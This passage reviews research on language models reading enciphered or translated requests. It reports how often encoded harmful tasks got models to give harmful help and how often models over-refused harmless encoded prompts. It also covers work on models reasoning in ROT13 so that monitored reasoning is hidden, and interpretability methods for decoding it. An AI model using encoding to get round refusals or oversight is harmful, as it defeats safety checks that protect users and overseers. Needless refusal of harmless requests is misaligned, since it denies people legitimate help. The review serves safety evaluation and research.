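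For each form, they reported how often a model gave harmful help and its *operative understanding rate*, which is the share of all replies that identify the task and treat it as the one to answer. A refusal that names the task counts, but an accurate translation does not, because the model has treated the message as a language exercise.

| Model | Toki Pona: task recovered | Toki Pona: harmful help | Caesar: task recovered | Caesar: harmful help |
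|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 2.9% | 96.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 56.2% | 100.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 41.0% | 28.6% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.8% | 9.5% | 68.6% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | 40.0% | blocked | blocked |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 13.3% | blocked | blocked |

GPT-4o gave harmful help with three of the 105 tasks in Toki Pona and three in the Caesar cipher. But it addressed the intended task in 96.2% of the Caesar replies and only 15.2% of the Toki Pona replies, so its low rate of harmful help is much better evidence of refusal in the Caesar cipher than in Toki Pona.

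Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Max also recovered almost every task from the Caesar cipher and gave almost no harmful help. If those figures are right, a cipher does not generally stop a model from using what it reads to decide whether to refuse. But recovering a task does not guarantee refusal. When Jiang and colleagues wrote the tasks in formal logic notation, GPT-4o recovered 94.3% of them and gave harmful help with 52.4%. The two Claude models returned only blocked or empty outputs for the Caesar cipher, so their results don't show whether they could read it.

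The comparison between Toki Pona and the Caesar cipher is imperfect because a Caesar cipher preserves every letter of the message, whereas a translation into Toki Pona loses detail. When Jiang and colleagues put the vague Toki Pona wording into equally vague English, GPT-4o recovered 66.7% of the tasks, and it recovered 99.0% when the English was explicit. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the vague wording and would have affected even a reader who knew Toki Pona perfectly.

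A model can also identify the task and still have a low operative understanding rate. In a further test with clearer Toki Pona, the automated judge found that GPT-4o had correctly identified the task in 78.1% of its replies. Yet in 85.7% of the replies, it treated the message as something other than a task to carry out or refuse, such as a text to translate. The rate counts only replies in which the model both recovers the content and treats it as a request. A model that decoded a message perfectly but discussed it only as a puzzle, as some of Frank's models may have done, would score zero.

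The rate for the Caesar cipher may be too high, because the scoring rules differed between forms. The judge assumed that a general refusal of a plain English request showed recognition of the task, but required a refusal of a Toki Pona request to name the task. If the judge applied the English rule to the Caesar cipher, a bare "I can't help with that" would have counted as recovery.

That assumption can fail even for requests in plain language. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that handle images as well as text. One of them, Baichuan, gave a brief refusal to a request about secretly recording someone, but judged the same request harmless when asked about it separately. Two human readers checked GPT-4o's Toki Pona replies and found recovery rates of 21.0% and 13.3%, close to the judge's 15.2%. Jiang and colleagues report no such check for the Caesar cipher, so the 96.2% is less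 certain.

### What a decoding can prove

A correct decoding is stronger evidence of content reconstruction when the model was less likely to write the same words without decoding them. A model might guess "the early bird catches the worm" from a few letters. It would be very unlikely to guess "seven green spoons arrived before Thursday", so an exact decoding of that sentence is strong evidence of content reconstruction, provided that the words appear nowhere else in the prompt. But it isn't evidence that the model had recovered the words before it began its reply.

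A wrong decoding is much weaker evidence that the model recovered nothing. In the benchmark by Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, GPT-4o-mini wrote "patience with your expectations" where the original message said "Patients with hypertension". Its only mistake in the rest of the sentence, which was about monitoring blood pressure, was writing "your" instead of "their". An exact-match score would count this as a failure, although the model had clearly recovered the medical topic. Other models may recover the words but make mistakes when writing them out.

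The absence of a written decoding is even weaker evidence, because a filter, a word limit or a refusal can stop a model from writing down what it has recovered. Zhang and colleagues could not measure decoding reliably for some encodings, and they explicitly decline to treat those cases as evidence that the model decoded nothing.

When Mistral answered a request about ransomware with *Hamlet*, the request's content evidently did not determine the reply. Some of it may still have been present in the model's middle layers, where only measurements of internal states could detect it.

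## Does refusing an encoded request show that the model understood it?

A refusal does not by itself show that a model understood an encoded request. The model may have decoded the request and recognised it as harmful, or it may have declined because the text looked odd, in which case it would also decline "water the plants" in the same cipher. If an evaluation sends only harmful requests, both kinds of model get the same high score.

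Researchers seldom include the harmless requests that would show whether a model is refusing the content or the disguise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* examined eleven papers on attacks that encode or otherwise disguise harmful requests. Nine included no harmless requests, and one included a single harmless prompt. Only one reported how often models treated disguised harmless requests as unsafe, and for one model the rate reached 40%. Frank's experiment also lacks this comparison.

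### Harmless partners for harmful prompts

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. One pair consists of a request for a fake charity's business plan and a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that refuses both may be reacting to the topic or to particular words. Some of the harmless prompts are borderline, so even a well-calibrated model might refuse a few.

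Safety training can make a model refuse indiscriminately, even when requests are in plain text. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. They trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The resulting model refused all of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, but it also refused 96% of the harmless ones and 95.75% of a set of school maths problems.

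Xue and colleagues argue that training had linked refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "Can you help me". They then replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless prompts built from the harmful requests. Refusals of maths problems fell to about 1%, while the model still refused 97% of the harmful prompts. It also refused 56% of the harmless prompts paired with them, so the change only reduced the problem. If a polite phrase can trigger refusal, an unusual alphabet might too, especially if the model saw few harmless examples written in it during safety training.

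### The harm gap

The *harm gap* measures how far refusal depends on whether a request is harmful:

Δ = r_harmful − r_harmless

Here r is the share of each kind of request that the model refuses. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, so its harm gap was 0.92 − 0.10 = +0.82. A model that refused every harmful request and no others would score +1. A model that refused everything or nothing would score 0.

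Medical researchers use the same measure, called Youden's J, to judge diagnostic tests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applied it to much larger models and plain-text questions about biology. On its results page, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The gap between Grok's two rates is therefore at least +0.92, and Kimi's is at most +0.09. The fifteen dangerous prompts are a separate set, not matched to the harmless ones, so differences in subject may account for part of these gaps.

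### Look-alike letters

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measured the harm gap in four small open models. The researchers sent each model all 200 JailbreakBench prompts in plain text, then again with many Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic lookalikes, which roughly quadruples the number of tokens. The encoded prompts also included a wrapper, a line of text announcing the encoding.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
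|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | +0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | +0.81 | 91% | 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | +0.79 | 93% | 48% | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | +0.37 | 91% | 63% | +0.28 |

The four models refuse between 91% and 99% of the encoded harmful prompts, but between 30% and 99% of the encoded harmless ones. On the harmful prompts alone, Llama would look slightly safer than Qwen, although Llama's refusals no longer depended on what was requested. Mistral would seem far safer with the encoding than without it, but its refusal rate rose even more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones.

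Llama lost its gap even though it could read the text. When asked to decode harmful prompts written in look-alike letters, the models scored between 0.88 and 0.98, and only Tülu scored noticeably lower on the harmless ones, at 0.78. Being able to read a request therefore didn't make refusal depend on its meaning. However, decoding was tested as a separate task, so the scores don't show that Llama had read these prompts before refusing them.

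The researchers also tried two encodings that the models could not decode at all. Refusal rates were again close to 100% for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model can therefore refuse 99% of encoded prompts whether it decodes them very well or not at all.

These rates include more than explicit refusals, because the judge, GPT-5 mini, was told to also count replies that only repeated the request or missed the task. Two AI annotators checked a sample of replies. Judging by their labels, 63% and 49% of the "refusals" were repetition or irrelevance. For the look-alike letters, leaving out replies that repeated the text changed Llama's gap by only 0.002, so repetition does not explain the result. Irrelevant answers stayed in the count, so the 99% is best read as the share of requests that Llama did not engage with.

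Length could also have distorted the gap, because the harmful prompts average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, but comparing prompts of similar length changed the gaps by at most 0.024. With 100 prompts of each kind, the losses for Llama, Tülu and Qwen are larger than chance would explain, but Mistral's loss of 0.09 could be due to chance.

### The wrapper on its own

An encoded prompt differs from a plain one in both its letters and its wrapper. To tell their effects apart, the researchers put the same wrapper around the unencoded English text. The next table comes from a separate run, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

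| Model | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: wrapper only | Harm gap: encoded | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: wrapper only | Harmless refused: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | 1% | 12% | 64% |

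Most of the loss in Llama's gap came from the wrapper, a single added line announcing that the request was encoded. With that line, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests written in ordinary English. A failure to decode can't explain those refusals, because there was nothing to decode. The wrapper also caused most of Tülu's loss. It had almost no effect on Qwen, whose loss of 0.25 came from the changed letters. In Mistral, the wrapper seemed to widen the gap and the changed letters to narrow it, although the widening could be due to chance. Announcing that a request is encoded is therefore enough to trigger refusals in some chatbots, whereas Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that separate content guards block text for its format alone.

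The wrapper-only condition presents plain English as encoded text, so some of Llama's refusals may be a reaction to that mismatch rather than to the mention of encoding. The study also has no condition that uses look-alike letters without the wrapper. Its estimate of the letters' effect therefore applies only when the wrapper is present, and the letters alone might have a larger or smaller effect.

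### Readiness to refuse

A harm gap can shrink even if the model remains just as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it becomes readier to refuse everything, both refusal rates move towards 100% and the difference between them has to fall. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this readiness from the ability to discriminate, which it measures as

d′ = z(r_harmful) − z(r_harmless)

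The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the method to 13 models. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The kind of system prompt accounted for 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in readiness to refuse, but only 8% of the variation in d′. All 13 models were more ready to refuse when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering.

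The same formula suggests another explanation for the wrapper's effect on Llama, since a wrapper is also text around a request. In the second run, Llama refused 93% of harmful and 10% of harmless plain-text prompts, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.76. If the wrapper left d′ unchanged and only made Llama more likely to refuse, so that it refused 83% of harmless prompts, the formula predicts that it would refuse 99.99% of harmful ones, a harm gap of +0.17. The measured gap was +0.16. Llama may therefore have distinguished harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, with the gap shrinking because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%.

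Qwen's figures don't fit that explanation. Qwen refused 33% of harmless encoded prompts, so if its d′ had stayed at the plain-text value, it should have refused about 99% of the harmful ones. It refused 88%. The evidence that encoding impaired discrimination is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama, even though Qwen kept much more of its harm gap. These calculations assume two bell curves of equal width, which may be wrong for refusals. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also leaves open whether the encoding erased the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts or only pushed both refusal rates to the ceiling, and suggests that a graded measure of refusal could help settle this.

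### A second encoding

When the researchers used bold letters from Unicode's mathematical alphabet instead, Llama kept some of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. Llama, Qwen and Tülu all decoded this text perfectly. Llama refused 59% of the harmful prompts and 41% of the harmless ones, a gap of +0.18. Qwen refused 86% and 9%, and its gap of +0.77 was close to its plain-text value. Mistral could not read the bold letters and, by the judge's count, refused every prompt of both kinds, so its gap of zero doesn't show how it treats harmful prompts it can read.

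The refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts matter as well as the gap between them, because similar gaps can come from very different behaviour. In the same run, Tülu refused 44% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones in bold letters, a gap of +0.38. In look-alike letters it refused 93% and 51%, a gap of +0.42.

The other five encodings in this comparison were unusable for most or all of the four models. None of the models could read Base64, for example, and with some other encodings the replies too often just repeated the text. The findings therefore rest on two encodings, neither of which requires the letter-by-letter decoding that ROT13 does.

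### Whether more training restores the gap

The four models differ in many ways besides their safety training. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers tested three successive versions of Tülu 3, which its developers released after each training stage. The first stage used example answers, the second used comparisons between better and worse answers, and the third used tasks with checkable solutions.

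| Tülu 3, look-alike letters | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm gap, plain text | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Harm gap, encoded | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Difference | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Encoded harmful prompts refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |

Both gaps grew by about a quarter of a point, so encoded prompts remained as far behind plain ones as before. Someone who looked only at the last row would see a small decline in safety instead of a clear improvement. Most of that improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless prompts. In plain text, these refusals fell from 45% to 16%. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that safe prompts resembling unsafe ones helped prevent such refusals in the first stage. But the largest fall came in the second stage, so those prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

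### What a harm gap can prove

A clearly positive gap under encoding is evidence that something in the message influenced the refusals. Qwen's gap of +0.77 in bold letters would be very hard to explain if Qwen had reacted only to the format, because harmful and harmless prompts had the same format. Its refusals may still have depended on a few decoded trigger words rather than on a representation of harm. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two prompts still differ in some of their words.

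A gap of zero shows that refusal does not track harm in that format, but it is not evidence that the model has no representation of the harm. Llama may have represented which encoded requests were harmful and still refused them all because of the wrapper. It may equally have refused them before working out what they meant, or without ever working it out. Any of these would produce the same 99% refusal rate for harmful and harmless requests.

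The researchers tried to settle this with a linear probe. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it to the models' states on encoded versions of the same prompts. It separated them almost perfectly in all four models, but it could have done so by recognising individual requests rather than by detecting harm. On encoded requests it had not seen, it scored between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. It scored higher on new plain-text prompts. This may mean that encoding degrades the representation of harm, but the researchers withdrew the result and do not make that claim.

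## What happens inside a model when it decodes a cipher?

The logit lens is a better test of whether a model has decoded a message than a trained probe, which can learn the enciphered spelling "cynagf" from its training examples. If the logit lens ranks "plants" first at some layer, and the word isn't elsewhere in the prompt, the model has decoded it by that layer. Several studies have found English words in the middle and later layers of models that work with ciphers. However, most of those models were writing in cipher, and a model needs the English word before it can encode it. There is less evidence on whether the word also appears when a model reads ciphertext, which matters more for refusal.

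### Writing in cipher

*Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Gross, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on ten ciphers and fifteen common words, such as "water" and "horse". In the translation task, the prompt gave the English word and asked for it in cipher. In the reverse dictionary task, it gave only a short definition, so the model had to work out the word before encoding it. The prompts included two or three worked examples, and the researchers told the models not to reason first. The table shows how many of the 30 answers per cipher were exactly right.

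| Cipher | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Rail fence | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Caesar | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| ROT13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

Llama scored zero on seven ciphers, and GPT-5 made one mistake in 300 answers. The scoring was strict, and many of Llama's and Gemma's wrong answers were off by only one or two characters. GPT-5 can also work through a problem in hidden text before it replies, and an instruction not to think may not have prevented that.

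The researchers applied the logit lens only to prompts that a model had answered correctly. For Llama's written ciphers, that leaves Leetspeak, Pig Latin and the rail fence, which rearranges a word's letters. When Llama turned "water" into "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. It began to break into pieces such as "wat" and "wa" at layer 28, and the cipher characters appeared only in the last two layers. In Qwen, the English word was present at layer 32 of 36, and the encoded characters were present in the last two layers. In a Leetspeak example from the dictionary task, the word was present at layer 33 of Gemma's 42 layers, and Gemma encoded it at layer 40.

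These examples show the order of the steps a model takes to encode a word, but not that it can decode one. In the translation task, "water" was already in the prompt, and in the dictionary task, the model worked out the word from an English definition. The paper also describes the dictionary task inconsistently. In the methods section the model writes in cipher, but in the results section it reads "znpuvar" as "machine". The layer numbers fit the methods section, because encoding the word comes last.

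Gross and colleagues also asked the models to translate from cipher into English. The logit lens showed the whole English word and no letter-by-letter translation. This result was almost inevitable because they had chosen words that are single tokens, so the correct next output was always a whole word. A model could work through the letters in its earlier layers without any single letter becoming a likely next token.

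When Gemma wrote Base64, the logit lens showed the first two characters of the answer but didn't show the English word at any layer. Gemma got these answers right, so the identity of the word must have influenced the output. It may have memorised the Base64 forms of common words or word beginnings, or it may have held the word in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. Either way, a model can use a word that the logit lens never shows. Conversely, Lincroft and colleagues point out that a word that ranks highest at one layer may be overwritten later, so finding it there doesn't establish that the model used it.

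### How models represent the format

The same study contains evidence that models represent encoding itself. Gross and colleagues averaged the internal representations of 45 prompts for each of 16 natural languages and ten ciphers. In Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the ciphers formed a cluster. The languages nearest the cluster included Inupiaq and Kalaallisut, which are rare in training data. ROT13 was in this cluster in Llama 3.1 8B, although that model had not written any word correctly in ROT13. Some of the clustering may come from tokenisation, since ciphertext and rare languages both split into many short tokens.

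The researchers then changed the model's states to see whether the format affected its output. They took the average difference between ROT13 text and its English translation and added it to the states at layers 7 to 14. Llama 3.1 8B began to give replies that GPT-4o labelled as Swahili, Welsh, Somali and other languages. Llama 3.2 3B answered dictionary and translation prompts mostly in ROT13 even when the difference was computed from a shift of 7 or 21 letters instead of 13. The added difference apparently represented something like "shifted alphabet" without specifying the shift. A representation that coarse could let a model announce that a text is in cipher, but decoding the text requires the exact shift.

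Models also separate content from written form in ordinary languages. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-13B to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Pieces of the word appeared in Latin letters between layers 20 and 40, although neither script is Latin. The researchers found the same pattern, at varying rates, in other models and scripts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of script for Hindi depended heavily on a few attention heads in the later layers. The researchers copied the states of five of these heads from a Devanagari prompt into a Latin-script one. This switched 36% of replies to Devanagari when they copied the states for the first token only, and all replies when they copied them throughout.

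This is better evidence of an internal intermediate form than "water" and "w4t3r", because the prompt did not supply the Latin spelling. But the intermediate form follows the word's pronunciation, so a model could use it to convert one spelling into another without representing anything about tigers.

### Reading altered words

To study reading, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, used words with scrambled letters, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship". The first and last letters stayed in place. Scrambling isn't a cipher, because no fixed rule reverses it, but it also forces a model to recover a familiar word from an unfamiliar string of tokens. At each layer ℓ they compared the state x at the original word with the state y at the last token of the scrambled one:

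score_ℓ = (x_ℓ · y_ℓ) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖y_ℓ‖)

The score is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the states started out unrelated and generally became more similar layer by layer. The score was close to 1 by the last layer with a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 with all of them scrambled. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Removing the surrounding sentence made little difference, so the models relied mainly on the letters.

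A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the states of two unrelated words are at the same layer. However, Wei and colleagues also found that lower scores went with larger changes in how the model continued the text. Their results suggest that a model recovers an altered word gradually and sometimes incompletely. If models recover enciphered words the same way, a gate in the middle layers would act on a partly recovered word. That would fit the late rise in the detection score that Frank found in Phi, although a substitution cipher leaves far fewer familiar letters to work from than scrambling does.

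### Learning a code from examples

A model can get better at handling encoded text without recovering the original words, so a researcher needs a comparison that shows what the model has learned from the code. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) built one in *ICL CIPHERS* by replacing whole words or word pieces with unrelated ones, either consistently or inconsistently. In the consistent version, every "love" in a set of reviews might become "today". In the inconsistent version, each "love" becomes a different random word, so there is no code to learn.

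The inconsistent version is a useful control because it replaces the same words as the consistent version and leaves the same words in English, so both look equally garbled. A model that only detected that the text was strange, or relied on the words left in English, should do equally well on both. If a model does better on the consistent version, it must have picked up some of the regularity in the code.

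The next table shows accuracy with 20 solved examples in the prompt, first with inconsistent and then with consistent replacement. Guessing would score about 25% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the right ending for a passage, and 50% on the other tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
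| Amazon reviews: positive or negative | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag: choose an ending | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande: what a pronoun refers to | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

Most of the gains were small but statistically significant. On Amazon reviews, Llama's advantage grew from 7.6 points with 20 examples to 10.1 with 50. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was more accurate on both kinds of text, but the gap between the two kinds was no larger.

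These gains don't show that the models recovered the original words. The examples came with their answers, so a model could learn by formal processing alone that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive, without connecting "today" with "love". On HellaSwag, single words don't predict the answer in this way, but a model could still use repetition, because a consistent code preserves it. If "school" occurs in both the passage and the right ending, its encoded form does too.

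Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence with the logit lens. They took 30 common words from the Amazon reviews and examined Llama's state just before each place where one had been replaced. At that point the model is predicting the next word, and they measured

rank difference = rank(original) − rank(substitute)

Rank 1 is the most probable word. If "love" ranks 40th and its substitute, "today", ranks 10th, the difference is +30, so the model gives the substitute a higher probability. As examples accumulated, the difference went from negative to positive in the deeper layers with the consistent code, but showed no trend with the inconsistent code. Fang and colleagues describe the trends as "promising, albeit weak".

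The model had evidently begun to predict "today" where English would have "love". But it made this prediction before reaching the substitute, so the result doesn't show whether the model recovers "love" when it reads "today". Repetition might also explain the trend. By the fifteenth example, the prompt contains "today" many times, and models tend to predict words that have occurred recently. The inconsistent code doesn't control for this, because it spreads the replacements over many words. A better comparison would be the rank of "today" where "love" doesn't belong. If it rose just as much there, the model would have learned only that "today" was common.

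A model may also learn what encoded words mean without undoing the cipher. *Rashid* (2026) enciphered several languages with an unknown letter substitution and gave a model word meanings and example translations. The model could not decipher the text, and usually mistook enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French for English. It still managed some translation, which the paper attributes to learning the enciphered language as if it were a new one. Such a model could represent that a line is about plants without being able to write out the original line, so the test for content reconstruction would miss this representation.

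*ALICE* (2025) describes a network built to solve substitution ciphers. Its early layers use letter frequencies, its middle layers form word structures, and its final layers correct single letters. The task doesn't require the network to represent what the message is about. English words in a model's middle layers are therefore evidence that it reconstructs the content, but they don't rule out that it is processing only letter patterns and word forms.

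### A model trained to reason in ROT13

The most detailed readings of encoded text come from a model that learned to write its reasoning in ROT13. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) examines whether researchers could still read that reasoning if a model encoded it.

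The researchers collected about 85,500 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They converted the reasoning to ROT13, left the answers in English and trained the model on the result. Prompting alone had not produced legible ROT13 reasoning in any of the open models they tried, though Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it.

The model then answered 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps, and got 72% right. For example, to give the capital of the first American female astronaut's home state, it had to identify Sally Ride and then California, neither of which was in the question. The right person appeared in its encoded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

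At around layer 58 of 80, the logit lens was most likely to show the English version of the word the model was writing. For a question about the US president in 1905, the words from layer 40 are mostly unrelated fragments, though "Roosevelt" already appears several times. At layer 60, a reader can follow most of the reasoning. Fang and Marks got the best transcripts from layer 58, after removing the words to which the lens gave a low probability.

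A small language model turned these word lists into prose without seeing the original reasoning, and it sometimes added content of its own. In one case, the encoded reasoning correctly named Hillary Clinton as secretary of state in 2009, but the word list also contained the fragment "Cond". The small model opened its version with Condoleezza Rice, Clinton's predecessor. The fragment may reflect a name that the large model considered but did not write. The sentence about Rice came from the small model, so the word lists are better evidence than the finished prose.

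Like Gross and colleagues, Fang and Marks were mainly observing a model about to encode a word, but they also ran a test that comes closer to measuring meaning. They recorded the model's state after the plain English words "Sally Ride", subtracted its average state after random words, and compared the difference with its states during the encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the ROT13 text mentioned the name. They used only English to compute the difference, so it can't have been fitted to the spelling "Fnyyl Evqr". The model's states for the encoded name and the English one must therefore have had something in common.

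That similarity stood out most from a random control at around layer 20, much earlier than the layer where the logit lens worked best. So information about an encoded word can be present long before the lens shows the word. A researcher using only the lens would have placed the content's appearance almost forty layers too late. The decoded content might therefore already exist at the layer of Frank's gate, in a form that neither the gate nor the lens detects.

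The model probably also used the reasoning it had encoded, since its answers were more often right when that reasoning spelled the state correctly. This is only a correlation, though, and the model might have worked out the state directly from the English question. The training could also have made the model's internal states unusually easy to read. Fang and Marks changed the model only slightly and trained it on translations of its own English reasoning, which may have encouraged it to keep reasoning in English internally and add the encoding at the end. A model that developed its own code during training might have internal states that are harder to read.

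### Recovering words and computing with them

A model that can translate a cipher can't necessarily reason in it. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested up to ten models on each of 28 ciphers. They trained or prompted the models to solve maths problems while reasoning in cipher, and separately checked whether the models could translate the ciphertext into English. Accuracy on the problems could drop significantly even when the translations were accurate. The best models reasoned well in familiar ciphers such as ROT13 but struggled with less common ones.

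Translation mostly requires a model to recover a word and write it down. Reasoning also requires it to combine what it has recovered. Suppose a baker has twelve rolls and sells five. A model might translate both numbers correctly and still fail to work out that seven are left if it has to write all its working in cipher. We can't tell from the wrong answer where the model made its mistake. It may have failed to recover its earlier steps in a form it could compute with, or it may have reached seven and then encoded it incorrectly.

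This matters for refusal because a model also has to combine words to judge a request. To recognise "xvyy gur jrrqf" ("kill the weeds") as harmless, it has to connect "kill" with "weeds". A model that recovers the two words separately may not represent the request as a whole. In that case, an accurate translation would not show that the model had represented the whole request before it began to write. Guo and colleagues measured mathematical reasoning, so their result makes it plausible that models fail this way when judging harm, but doesn't demonstrate it.

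They also found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their training text, and that extra training improved this reasoning only slowly. Frank's cipher was a random rearrangement of the alphabet, taught by examples in the prompt, so the models are very unlikely to have been trained on it. Findings about ROT13 may therefore be weak evidence of what those models could do.

### Silent and written-out decoding

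How much of this matters depends on whether the model decodes the cipher silently, within a single forward pass, or writes out the plain text. In silent decoding, the layers have to recover the words, combine them and influence the next token in that one pass. Once the plain text is in the context, in either the reply or the reasoning, the model may already have started complying with the request. The question then is whether it will act on the text it has just produced, rather than whether it can represent encoded content.

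*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), a blog post, tested how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could decode messages without reasoning first. Every character was shifted a fixed distance along Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, and Claude had to reply with only the decoded message. Claude could work out small shifts for itself, but its success rate, measured on six messages per shift, generally fell as the shifts grew. The exception was a shift of 118,784, which turns Latin letters into Byzantine musical symbols. Claude decoded these almost perfectly.

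Tokenisation may explain part of this. One public OpenAI tokeniser splits almost all of these symbols into three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third follows alphabetical order. Claude's tokeniser isn't public, but if it works similarly, the symbols amount to a simple code. People therefore can't reliably judge whether a model can decode a cipher silently by how hard it looks to them.

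The post describes the decoding as happening in a single forward pass, but that applies only to the first token of the reply. After Claude has written "I am somewhat", it can use those words to confirm the shift and guess what follows. A stricter test would pose an enciphered question whose one-word answer isn't in the message. If the first token of a model's reply to "jung pbybhe vf tenff" ("what colour is grass") is "green", the model must have decoded at least part of the question before writing anything, though it might have decoded only "grass" and guessed the rest.

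Current models can often recover the plain text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 Base64 messages respectively, and between 53 and 55 of 56 messages in hexadecimal, another standard encoding. A refusal mechanism acting at the end of the prompt could use only what the model had recovered by then, which these scores don't measure.

### Reading the states of larger models

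The largest model in the studies above has 70 billion parameters and had special training in ROT13. There appears to be no 2026 study in which researchers read an enciphered message from the internal states of a larger, current model. Newer tools could make such a study possible, and researchers have already used two of them on Claude models.

The *Jacobian lens*, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, refines the logit lens. The logit lens treats a middle-layer state as if it were already in the format of the last layer. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer affect the last layer, averaged over a thousand prompts:

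logit lens: W h_ℓ
Jacobian lens: W J_ℓ h_ℓ

Here W is the output matrix and J_ℓ the averaged effect, and both formulas leave out a rescaling step. Including J_ℓ makes earlier layers readable, although the output for the first third of the model is still mostly noise. In one example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified a protein's biological function from its raw sequence of letters. Reading meaning from such a sequence resembles reading it from ciphertext, so the lens might show "plants" while the model processes "jngre gur cynagf", at layers where the logit lens finds nothing. In its basic form, the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

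In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The descriptions are often right about the theme but include made-up details. A description of the gardening line might correctly mention plants but wrongly mention pruning. Such an error would be serious if the detail determined whether a request was harmful.

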